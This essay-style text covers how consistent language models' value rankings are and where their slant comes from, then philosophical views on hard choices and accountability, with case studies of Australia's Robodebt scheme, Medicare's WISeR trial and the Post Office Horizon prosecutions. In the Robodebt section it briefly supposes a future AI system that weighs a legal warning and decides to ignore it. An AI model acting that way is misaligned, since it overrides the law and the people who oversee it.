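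Across 16 set-ups, with models' step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest rate, 80.1%. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3% with reasoning. The smaller model's higher score counts against the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that consistency grows with size. Reasoning raised the scores of every version of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

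The test is strict, because one reversal in six steps is enough to fail. If reversals were independent, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about one step in twelve was reversed. When the models compared two versions from the same series directly, their answers matched the intended order of strength about 97% of the time.

Religion and personal freedom, the values most obviously at stake in the head teacher's question, had the lowest pass rates. With reasoning switched on, models passed 43% of comparisons about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom, but 89% of those about life and species. This is compatible with the 98.6% accuracy for religious outcomes in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, because a model can rank a fixed list predictably and still respond erratically when one item becomes stronger or weaker. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce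 disagreements in the texts they learned from.

These results support a limited version of the functional view. Large models have broad priorities that stay stable under most changes of wording and setting, but their rankings are much less reliable on divisive issues. Forced choices also differ from ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead examines real conversations with a language model and organises the values found there into a hierarchy. This evidence is closer to what the head teacher would encounter, although someone still has to interpret which value a reply expresses.

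### Where the values come from

If the model does lean towards permitting headscarves, the head teacher may ask where that leaning came from. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared the results with the rankings of more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most of the models clustered together, which the researchers considered consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. However, they used another language model, Llama 3.3, to simulate the politicians, and its own slant may have distorted their positions. The similarity between the models is therefore better established than their distance from any real politician.

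Larger models also ranked the wider set of outcomes more similarly to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on overlapping collections of text. If thousands of schools consult such models, they may all receive advice with the same slant, whereas head teachers' own mistakes would vary from school to school.

Cultural slant is harder to measure. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini found that it favoured the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues asked their five models to compare 15 countries on matters of taste, such as which had the more interesting culture or the better "vibes", and on facts such as life expectancy. On taste, Claude, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen all leaned towards the Global South, so a developer's home country does not predict the direction of its model's slant. All five models favoured the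 North more when they answered the bare question than when they wrote a video script. An auditor who asks only the bare question will therefore tend to find more favouritism towards the North than most users would encounter.

Companies also shape their models' values deliberately. Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants the model to have. Critics can object to those aims, as they could to Ofqual's published equation, but the document doesn't show how far the model fulfils them. Anyone with Ofqual's equation and the data could work out which grades a school would get, whereas nobody can calculate from a constitution what Claude will recommend about face veils.

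One alternative is to give the model the values of the public. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who deliberate on a contested issue. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it had not been trained on. But they simulated the assembly by building profiles of citizens from American census data and collecting preferences for those profiles. Even a real assembly of Americans would have no obvious claim to decide what pupils wear in Leicester or Lyon. Parents who want a plain uniform and parents who want religious freedom would each prefer a model trained on their own side's views, and a more consistent model would only apply whichever views were chosen more faithfully.

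### When neither option is better

All these measurements place outcomes on a single scale, and some philosophers doubt that values fit on one. John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that there are many separate values and that they are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure determines the best balance between them. Some choices can still be better than others. Teaching may clearly suit someone better than surgery, he writes, even if no single profession is best for her.

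Suppose the head teacher has narrowed her choice to two policies. One lets pupils wear any religious dress that leaves the face visible. The other requires everybody to wear a plain uniform but lets families apply for exemptions. After much thought, she finds neither policy better. If they were equal, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better policy. She imagines adding a £5 discount on the plain uniform. This improves the uniform policy a little, but it still doesn't seem better than the other. So the original two policies were not equal.

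A utility scale cannot represent this, because if two policies each have a number, the first number must be higher than, lower than or equal to the second. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang adds a fourth possibility. Two options are *on a par* when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects. Chang calls a choice between such options a *hard choice*, and contrasts it with three situations in which tossing a coin would be permissible: the chooser lacks information, cannot compare the options at all, or is using a vague concept that she can make more precise either way. In a hard choice, Chang holds, the relation between the options never justifies tossing a coin, though there may be outside reasons to do so, such as saving time.

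If neither policy is better, it isn't obvious why the governors shouldn't toss a coin. Chang's answer is that people, unlike a coin, can commit to an option. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she distinguishes this from drifting into one. Someone who commits puts herself behind some feature of the option, which makes it more valuable and gives her new reasons to act on later. If the governors commit to being a school where pupils can be openly religious, they will have a reason to treat the next request, perhaps for a prayer room, more favourably, which they would not have if they had merely drifted into the same dress policy.

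In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that machines cannot exercise this power for people. A model might correctly predict which policy the governors would commit to, but predicting that someone will make a promise does not bind her to keep it. The interviewer objects that a model which ignores hard choices would still decide easy cases well. Chang replies with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of these choices need be bad, but the child has not made a life of her own.

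Chang rejects the idea that machines should only assist with decisions, because banks and social media companies already let them decide. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to build such systems. In recruitment, for example, a program would rank the candidates and flag to the hiring committee when two of them were on a par. The committee would clarify which values mattered most, and the program would use that answer in later cases. The project lasted one year and used simplified models, so it could not establish whether this works in a real organisation.

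The proposal faces two difficulties in a school. Other philosophers attribute the same cases to vagueness or ignorance, although a program that flagged them would be useful on those theories too. The more serious difficulty is that most people who argue about religious dress do not think the options are on a par. The secular parents and the parents of the girl who wants the veil each think their own option is better. A program that labelled this a hard choice would be relying on a view that both sides reject. Chang's account fits a person torn between two options better than it fits a community divided over them.

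Parity also complicates the findings on consistency. If two options are on a par, a model that has to choose can pick either without making a mistake. Some of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues counted under religion and personal freedom might therefore be harmless. But the models usually chose the same option almost every time and rarely split their choices, which gives little sign that these cases were hard for them. GPT-4o did choose "No preference" between lives in different countries when it could, but that answer does not distinguish between options that are equal and options that are on a par.

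Tasioulas also concludes that when several answers are reasonable, some of the variation between judges may be reasonable too. He criticises *Noise*, the book that reports large differences between judges' sentences, for treating bail as a forecast and neglecting matters such as the effect of detention on a defendant's children. Such variation is easier to accept for school uniforms than for prison sentences, where someone who serves four years longer than another person for the same act can fairly complain. Tasioulas acknowledges the conflict between a judge's freedom and equal treatment, and doubts that one solution will prove better overall.

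### Describing a dispute and settling it

The head teacher may only want the model to explain what each group of parents believes, which requires it to know their values but not to have any of its own. Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of this ability by telling models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from those of real people as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. When the researchers used software to improve the instructions, the ratio fell to 1.94, but a head teacher who wanted to know what Jordanians thought would still have learned more by asking Indonesians than by asking the model.

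That is a poor result, but it concerns multiple-choice answers from models that companies have since replaced. Choosing the right point on a scale is also different from explaining why a pupil wears a headscarf. The head teacher could check the model's summary by asking the pupil and the secular parents whether it describes their reasons fairly. If both sides say it does, the summary is good for the head teacher's purposes, whatever the model does or does not care about. She should still check what it leaves out, because a summary that presents a ban and full permission as the only options excludes every compromise.

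It may also matter who settles the dispute. Tasioulas compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing criminals. Patients mainly want an accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. He thinks that a defendant sentenced by a robot loses something even if there is a single correct sentence and the robot finds it. In his view, the robot does not share in human solidarity, cannot answer for its decision as a judge can, and is not a fellow citizen. He values democratic participation for a similar reason, because taking part in decisions affirms people's status as free and equal members of a community.

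A defendant who expects a harsh or prejudiced judge might gladly give up this reciprocity for a fairer sentence. Tasioulas identifies a drawback of automation, but someone still has to weigh it against the benefits, and the balance will vary between decisions. Agreeing a school uniform policy takes people only a few meetings, the policy lasts for years, and the parents who lose the vote may care a lot about having been heard. The balance is different for 15 million grant applications a month.

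People can also give a machine authority that it does not have on its own. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI, though he regards this as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. The governors could similarly vote to follow the model's recommendations on dress, as two companies agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. The vote would make the recommendations binding. The governors could reverse it, and they would have to defend it to parents who objected. *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* (Tasioulas, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that its use results from a series of human choices and that people should ask who gets to make them.

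Suppose a future model ranks outcomes consistently in any wording and any setting, and explains each pupil's reasons better than the head teacher can. If it also acted on its ranking, it would fully satisfy the functional definition, and its descriptions would leave little to criticise. It might also have something at stake in the outcome, which would weaken Smith's objection. The parents would still disagree about whose values it should apply. Like a wise and well-informed visitor from another town, it could give advice that the governors would be foolish to ignore, but it would have no vote at their meeting.

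## Robodebt: who answers for an automated debt

The Australian scheme called Robodebt tests the last step of the argument, that somebody must give reasons for a decision and answer for the result. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, used tax records and software to look for people it had overpaid. Many people who received a debt notice could not find out how the government had calculated the sum or who had decided that they owed it. The Federal Court declared in November 2019 that the method could not prove a debt. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify, to find out how the scheme had begun and why it had lasted so long.

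### From a tax record to a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. Tax records show only what an employer paid someone over a period that may be the whole financial year. Human Services had for years compared tax records with its own and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

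Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, describes what replaced these reviews in the overview of her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

1. Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told her to go online and explain why.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had entered.
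4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department assumed that it had overpaid her. It could add a 10% penalty.
5. It deducted the debt from her current benefits or demanded repayment. It could also send debt collectors and seize her tax refund.

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, some of them five years old, although the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people contacted responded. Some of the others had moved, and some thought they had finished dealing with the benefits office long ago. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

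### Half a year's wages

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of A$26,000, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports the A$26,000 as earned over the whole year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the benefit in this example is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

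| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | none claimed | A$175 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$425 |

Thirteen overpayments of A$425 make a debt of A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty, yet she owes nothing. The income total and the division are correct, but an average does not show what she earned in any particular fortnight. If her employer had entered the dates she worked, the software would have put all the income in the first half of the year and found no debt.

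Averaging can also miss real overpayments. A man who claims benefits all year and hides a single payment of A$3,900 has an average income of exactly A$150 a fortnight. Under the same rule, the software finds no overpayment, although he was not entitled to any benefit in the fortnight he was paid. Averaging was therefore a poor method even for a government that cared only about recovering money.

The woman's case needs less interpretation than the South African bank deposits, because her payslips would settle it. The department had the legal power to get that information from her employer, but under Robodebt she had to find it herself, perhaps from a business that had closed. She could also create the debt by logging on and confirming that she had earned A$26,000, because the software would then average that figure. Nobody had warned her that it would. By 27 January 2017 the department had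 based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. These debts were unproven but not necessarily false, since some of those people had probably received too much.

### What officials knew

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a memo that, according to Social Services, the plan would require new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change.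 A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

By January 2017 the press was running many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services got one of its own lawyers to advise that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials sent him the 2014 warning and claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. In fact, the plan had always allowed this. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system reflected the law, and ministers cited his report to answer critics.

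Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were cancelling debts, ruling that an average could not prove what anyone had earned. Human Services complied with each order but kept averaging other people's pay. It did not appeal, and since the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, few other debtors could learn of them. A law firm also concluded in draft advice in August 2018 that averaging was not allowed, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government changed its position only after two debtors went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income.

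Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, recommend a strong culture of ethics and systems for accountability as the best protection against automated decision-making. Australia already had an ombudsman and a tribunal, both staffed by people who could examine a debt. The tribunal members understood the problem but could correct only the cases before them, while the Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but relied on what officials told him.

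### Money and findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. That year it also settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 for each of some 400,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, including of what officials had known. The commission had also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

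SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Justice Jonathan Beach approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. They should receive the money before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and the government has promised a law to stop the payments from counting as income and reducing people's benefits. The company that financed the claim has gone to the appeals court over its share, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

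The findings about individuals took even longer. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes's published conclusion that Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but "chose to stay silent". In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred Campbell, Morrison and four other officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. She asked whether Morrison had known the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking.

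The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. Its reasons, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, included that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction. The commission's inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy began an investigation in April 2025. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Morrison.

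The deputy commissioner did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Getting officials to explain what they did to an inquiry may therefore do little to help convict them. She heard all 39 witnesses in private because she decided that the case did not meet the "exceptional circumstances" test for public hearings. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the law doesn't define those circumstances and that she could have set a lower bar. Her published report names the witnesses and runs to more than 440 pages, but readers cannot judge for themselves how witnesses answered difficult questions.

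### Was there a gap?

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper. He started from the usual view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires knowing enough about how it will behave. But the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning during use cannot always predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that holding them responsible for everything it does would be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

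Robodebt is not a case of this kind, because its software divided one number by another and the departments' own advisers had predicted that the answers could be wrong. Suppose instead that Human Services had used a learning system, and that tests had shown 5% of its notices to be false. Officials could not have predicted who would receive a false notice, but they could have predicted about 1,000 false notices in every 20,000. If they had sent every notice unchecked, the people who received false ones could fairly have blamed them. Matthias's argument is stronger when careful testing gave no sign of danger. Even then, the operators are like a doctor whose patient has an allergy that nobody could have known about, and people were causing harm of this kind without being to blame long before computers.

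In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands* as one of several obstacles to accountability that can arise even with simple programs. When many people contribute to a harm, those closest to the event may not have made the decisions, and no single contribution may seem enough to justify blame. In Robodebt, the lawyers who saw the legal problem did not run the scheme, the staff who took calls from debtors had not designed it, and the Cabinet committee approved a document that did not mention the averaging. Holmes needed 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents from the government to work out who had done what. She did so in less than a year, which suggests that responsibility could still be traced, though with difficulty.

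Nissenbaum also wrote about people who blame the computer, which is tempting because computers do work that a person used to answer for. The name Robodebt encourages this, and so does TRT World's description of a "faulty automated algorithm". Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, said the failure was one of human judgement about what the machine could do. She compared the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee. But the software could divide A$26,000 by 26 correctly, and a more capable employee with the same instructions would have got the same answer. Human Services ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff still used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond, and automation then allowed the department to make the same mistake far more often.

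Some philosophers deny that there is any responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a machine's complexity does not mean nobody is responsible for what it does. People decide who must answer for a technology, and they can reject one for which nobody answers. On this view, talk of a gap mainly helps those who want to avoid blame. Much of the Robodebt evidence supports her. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and people have little reason to hide a decision if no one could hold them responsible for it.

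However, the blame may not be proportionate to the harm. Some officials who kept the scheme going after April 2017 presumably believed the Ombudsman. If fifty people were each slightly careless, their combined fault may look small beside the suffering of hundreds of thousands of debtors. Those debtors may then get angry at whoever they can reach, often a call-centre worker with no power to change anything.

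### Causing, blaming, paying and explaining

Much of this dispute arises because "responsibility" can mean causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing compensation for it or having to give reasons for it. The woman's employer helped to cause her debt by entering the whole year, but had done nothing wrong, since the rules did not require more precise dates. Blame requires fault, such as hiding the legal warning or failing to ask about it. Compensation can be due without fault, as under the strict liability that Hildebrandt recommended at Nesta. The department would have owed the woman reasons even if the debt had been correct. Holmes found that people who really had been overpaid could not get clear information about how much they owed or why.

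Keeping these relations apart makes the outcome of Robodebt easier to assess. The state repaid the money and is paying compensation, but the funds come from taxpayers, including some of the scheme's victims. The anti-corruption findings do not show that the four people they cleared were faultless, because someone can be careless without being corrupt, and the settlement does not show that any particular official was guilty. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government said that former ministers "bear ultimate responsibility". This view suited a government that had beaten them at an election, but it also follows a normal principle of parliamentary government, under which a minister answers for her department whether or not she knew what it was doing.

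A machine can cause a debt, but it is hard to see how the Robodebt software could have deserved blame, since it did not understand what it was doing and could not have done otherwise. A more sophisticated system might weigh a legal warning and decide to ignore it, and some people would then want to blame it. Blaming it would achieve little unless it could care about the blame or change because of it. A machine could pay compensation only if the law let it own money, and somebody would first have to provide that money, so the arrangement would amount to an insurance fund in the machine's name.

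Giving reasons is the duty a machine comes closest to fulfilling. A simple program could have shown the woman that it had divided A$26,000 by 26, which is more than the debt notices explained. A language model could also answer her questions about the calculation. But if she replied that the calculation proved nothing, she would need somebody who could cancel the debt and stop the department from using the same method on others.

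### Reasons a debtor could accept

Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) argues that an institution that decides by algorithm owes the people affected a justification for the system and its outputs. Those people may reject the standards behind the justification. A bank, for example, may think that a correlation in past data is enough to refuse a loan, while the applicant thinks that only her own conduct should count. Binns's solution is *public reason*, an idea from political philosophy that those who exercise power over others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever else they disagree about. Under this requirement, the applicant also cannot dismiss a decision by appealing to a standard that only she holds.

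A defender of Robodebt could give the woman a fairly good argument. The tax office's total was genuine, and she knew better than anyone when she had worked. Officials could not phone the employer in each of 866,857 cases. If the department had dropped every case that got no reply, people who had been overpaid would have had good reason not to answer.

She could reasonably accept that she ought to help, but she could not be expected to accept that her silence turned an average into proof. Parliament had decided that benefits depend on actual income in each fortnight, and that rule bound the department as much as it bound her. The department had also told her to keep her payslips for six months, then asked for them years later.

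Robodebt is therefore an easy case for Binns, because the department broke a rule that both sides were supposed to follow. England's exam grades are a harder case, because reasonable pupils could disagree about whether stable standards were worth some unfair results. Public reason may permit several trade-offs and offer no way to choose between them. Someone must also decide which objections are reasonable, and powerful institutions may be quick to dismiss their critics.

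A justification is also useless if it is false, as the assurances to the Ombudsman were. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and release the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also suggests a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

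Three years later, another Australian department was still using an algorithm it had not properly explained. The algorithm determines how much home care older people receive and how soon. A professional interviews each applicant but cannot legally override the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman called the department's management of the system unreasonable and asked for a change in the law to let assessors override it. UA.News (2026), relaying an article in The Guardian, reports that he also found the department had not carried out the Robodebt recommendations on transparency. He had not tested whether the algorithm's decisions were clinically sound, so they may be sound even though the department explained them poorly.

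### When the institution answers

If no official deserves enough blame, perhaps the institution does. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people can hold an organisation responsible as they would a person, because its procedures let it form judgments, act on them and respond to reasons without depending on any one member. He warned that if people could blame only the members, the members' combined responsibility would sometimes fall short of the harm done, and people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that it did.

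Human Services fits much of this description. It received warnings, had procedures for referring tribunal decisions to lawyers, and could have stopped averaging at any time. The Australian state can also do things no individual official could, such as refund A$746 million and change the law. But an institution does not feel guilt or worry about its career, and it can disappear in a reorganisation. Human Services became Services Australia soon after the scheme collapsed, and the government that had launched Robodebt lost office in 2022.

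Individual officials can also avoid accountability by resigning. Holmes recommended changing the law so that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against former staff. This would make accountability harder to avoid, although a declaration is a mild consequence for someone who has retired. An institution can pay and explain, but if none of its officials expect to answer personally, they have less reason to read a legal warning carefully before a scheme begins.

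### Clinicians on a contractor's payroll

Medicare, the American public health insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people, took a different approach in January 2026, when it began a trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced that it would work with technology companies on *prior authorization*, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. CMS (2025) presents the trial as a way to spare patients unnecessary care and protect taxpayers' money. The trial covers 17 kinds of services that the agency links to overuse or fraud, and the companies earn a share of the savings (Homchick and Forsyth, 2025, *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Overuse of Medicare Services*).

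Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025) reports that the companies may use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the agency requires licensed clinicians to make every recommendation against payment. The American rule lets a patient who is refused knee surgery complain about a professional's judgment. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the software could create a debt unless a person produced evidence against it.

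But the clinician works for a company that makes money from refusals. If its share were 10% of the savings, the company would earn $800 when she refused an $8,000 treatment that the patient then never had, and nothing when she approved it. No Robodebt official was paid this way, yet the promise of savings was enough to discourage them from asking awkward questions. The agency has tried to limit the incentive. A company must process resubmitted requests at its own expense, loses its payment if the patient or provider wins an appeal, and may be removed from the trial if it is often wrong. These penalties work only if people challenge bad refusals, and a sick person may give up, as many Robodebt debtors did. To find out whether the clinicians exercise any judgment of their own, the agency could count how often they approve requests that the software had marked for refusal, and have independent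 doctors review a sample of unappealed refusals.

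## The Post Office Horizon convictions: accounting software believed over people

A clinician on a contractor's payroll may be reluctant to contradict the contractor's software. In Britain, people with far more formal independence accepted a computer's figures for about fifteen years, and sent innocent people to prison because of them. Since 1999, Post Office branches have used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as self-employed agents, were held responsible for any money Horizon showed as missing. Courts convicted about 1,000 people over 16 years, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which summarises the first report of the public inquiry. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the number who went to prison at 236.

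Horizon was not artificial intelligence and it decided nothing. It kept a running total, and people made every decision that followed.

### A shortfall without a loss

When a clerk sold stamps or paid out a pension, she entered the transaction at the counter, and Horizon updated the amount of cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's total, the difference was a shortfall. A shortfall could be caused by theft, by handing a customer £20 too much, or by a software fault that made Horizon's total too high.

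Suppose a clerk moves £1,000 from one till to another. Horizon should take £1,000 off the first till's total and add it to the second's. But the transfer doesn't appear on the second till's screen, so she enters it again. Horizon's total is now £1,000 lower for the first till and £2,000 higher for the second, so the branch seems to be £1,000 short although all the money is still there. A fault of roughly this kind was discovered at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk.

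The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they pay for shortfalls they could not explain. The accounts screen gave them no way to record a dispute over a figure, and they had to declare the accounts for one period before they could start the next. Some declared cash they did not have and hoped the error would correct itself. This was false accounting, a crime even if no money was missing.

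### Seema Misra and the people who checked the figure

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and shortfalls appeared almost at once. She rang the helpline, whose staff could explain how to balance the accounts but could not check whether the software had added up correctly. She used her own money to cover shortfalls and began to suspect her employees of stealing, which was a reasonable suspicion if the software's total was right. In January 2008, Post Office auditors found the branch nearly £75,000 short.

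The investigator, Jon Longman, worked for the Post Office, which was the supposed victim and wanted the money back. The Post Office also brought the prosecution, since English law allows companies to prosecute privately. Misra pleaded guilty to false accounting but denied theft.

Her expert, Charles McLachlan, wrote a series of reports on how Horizon might have gone wrong. On 1 March 2010 a Post Office lawyer, Jarnail Singh, sent two of them to Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. In *Memo from Jarnail A Singh to Gareth Jenkins* (2010), Singh called Jenkins "our Horizon Expert" and told him to talk to McLachlan about his concerns and rebut them. The Independent reports that Singh also asked that month for the "shortest span" of transaction logs that would disprove McLachlan's conclusions. The Post Office requested 13 months of logs, the period covered by her guilty plea, although she had run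 the branch for about two and a half years. The logs contained nearly half a million transactions, according to *Email from Gareth Jenkins to Charles McLachlan* (Jenkins, 2010).

The logs showed what Horizon had recorded, but not whether the records were correct, so McLachlan asked for material about the central system, which he estimated would take 42 hours to study. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Regina Misra attendance note for the case listed on 7/5/2010* (2010), the prosecution's note of the hearing on 7 May, the prosecution refused the request and told the defence to apply to the court. Judge Critchlow, shown the estimate, said the work would be "a complete waste of public money". It would have cost £4,200 at £100 an hour, in a case that concerned £75,000 and could send Misra to prison.

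The prosecuting barrister, Warwick Tatford, says in *Witness Statement* that he made sure the defence learned of the Callendar Square fault, and told both his instructing lawyers and Jenkins that they must disclose any others. They did not. About two weeks before the trial, Jenkins had written a note on a fault called the receipts and payments mismatch, which had affected about 60 branches. It is the first entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). The fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one at West Byfleet, so it could not have caused Misra's shortfall. But it would have shown the jury that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the sub-postmaster noticing.

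Jenkins gave evidence for the prosecution on 14 October 2010. He understood Horizon far better than anyone else in the courtroom, but he worked for the company that had supplied it. He later told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him, which is hard to reconcile with Tatford's account. Tatford told the inquiry in November 2023 that he had wondered whether he should have insisted on an independent prosecution expert.

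The trial lasted from 11 to 21 October, according to the published transcript, *Regina v Seema Misra* (2015). In his summing-up, Judge Stewart reminded the jurors that there was no direct evidence of Misra taking any money, and nothing showed that she had spent it. He also asked whether they accepted that Horizon was fundamentally reliable. An engineer had vouched for the system, an expert could offer only hypotheses because he had not seen the records, and Misra had admitted falsifying her accounts. The jurors convicted her unanimously, and she went to prison while pregnant (Wallis, 2015). The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021, along with those of 38 other people.

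### What the civil court found

That appeal succeeded largely because of a civil case. Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office, and their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal records of faults, which Misra's jury never saw. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Justice Peter Fraser of the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

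Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that Fraser described the 2000 to 2010 version of Horizon as "not remotely robust" and its successor as only slightly better. He had a higher opinion of the version introduced in 2017. Advice prepared for the Post Office, published by the inquiry as *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), conceded that apart from the finding on the 2017 version, the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point".

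The Post Office had argued that errors were very rare compared with the number of transactions. Even if that were true, it would be weak evidence that a figure used in a prosecution was reliable, because the Post Office selected accounts in which something had gone wrong, not a random sample of Horizon's output. Suppose Horizon produces a large false shortfall in one monthly account out of 10,000. A network of 12,000 branches would then have about 14 false shortfalls a year. If investigators pursue 60 large shortfalls a year and these 14 are among them, nearly a quarter of the people they pursue have no real shortfall, even though 99.99% of all accounts are free of such errors.

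### The presumption that a computer was working

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule comes from judges' decisions and originally concerned mechanical instruments. For some years Parliament made an exception for computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly at all relevant times.

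In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Parliament did so in 1999 without replacing it, so the ordinary presumption applied to computers too. The Post Office "emphatically supported" the change, according to Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an ‘outcome’*, and its Horizon-based prosecutions began in 2000.

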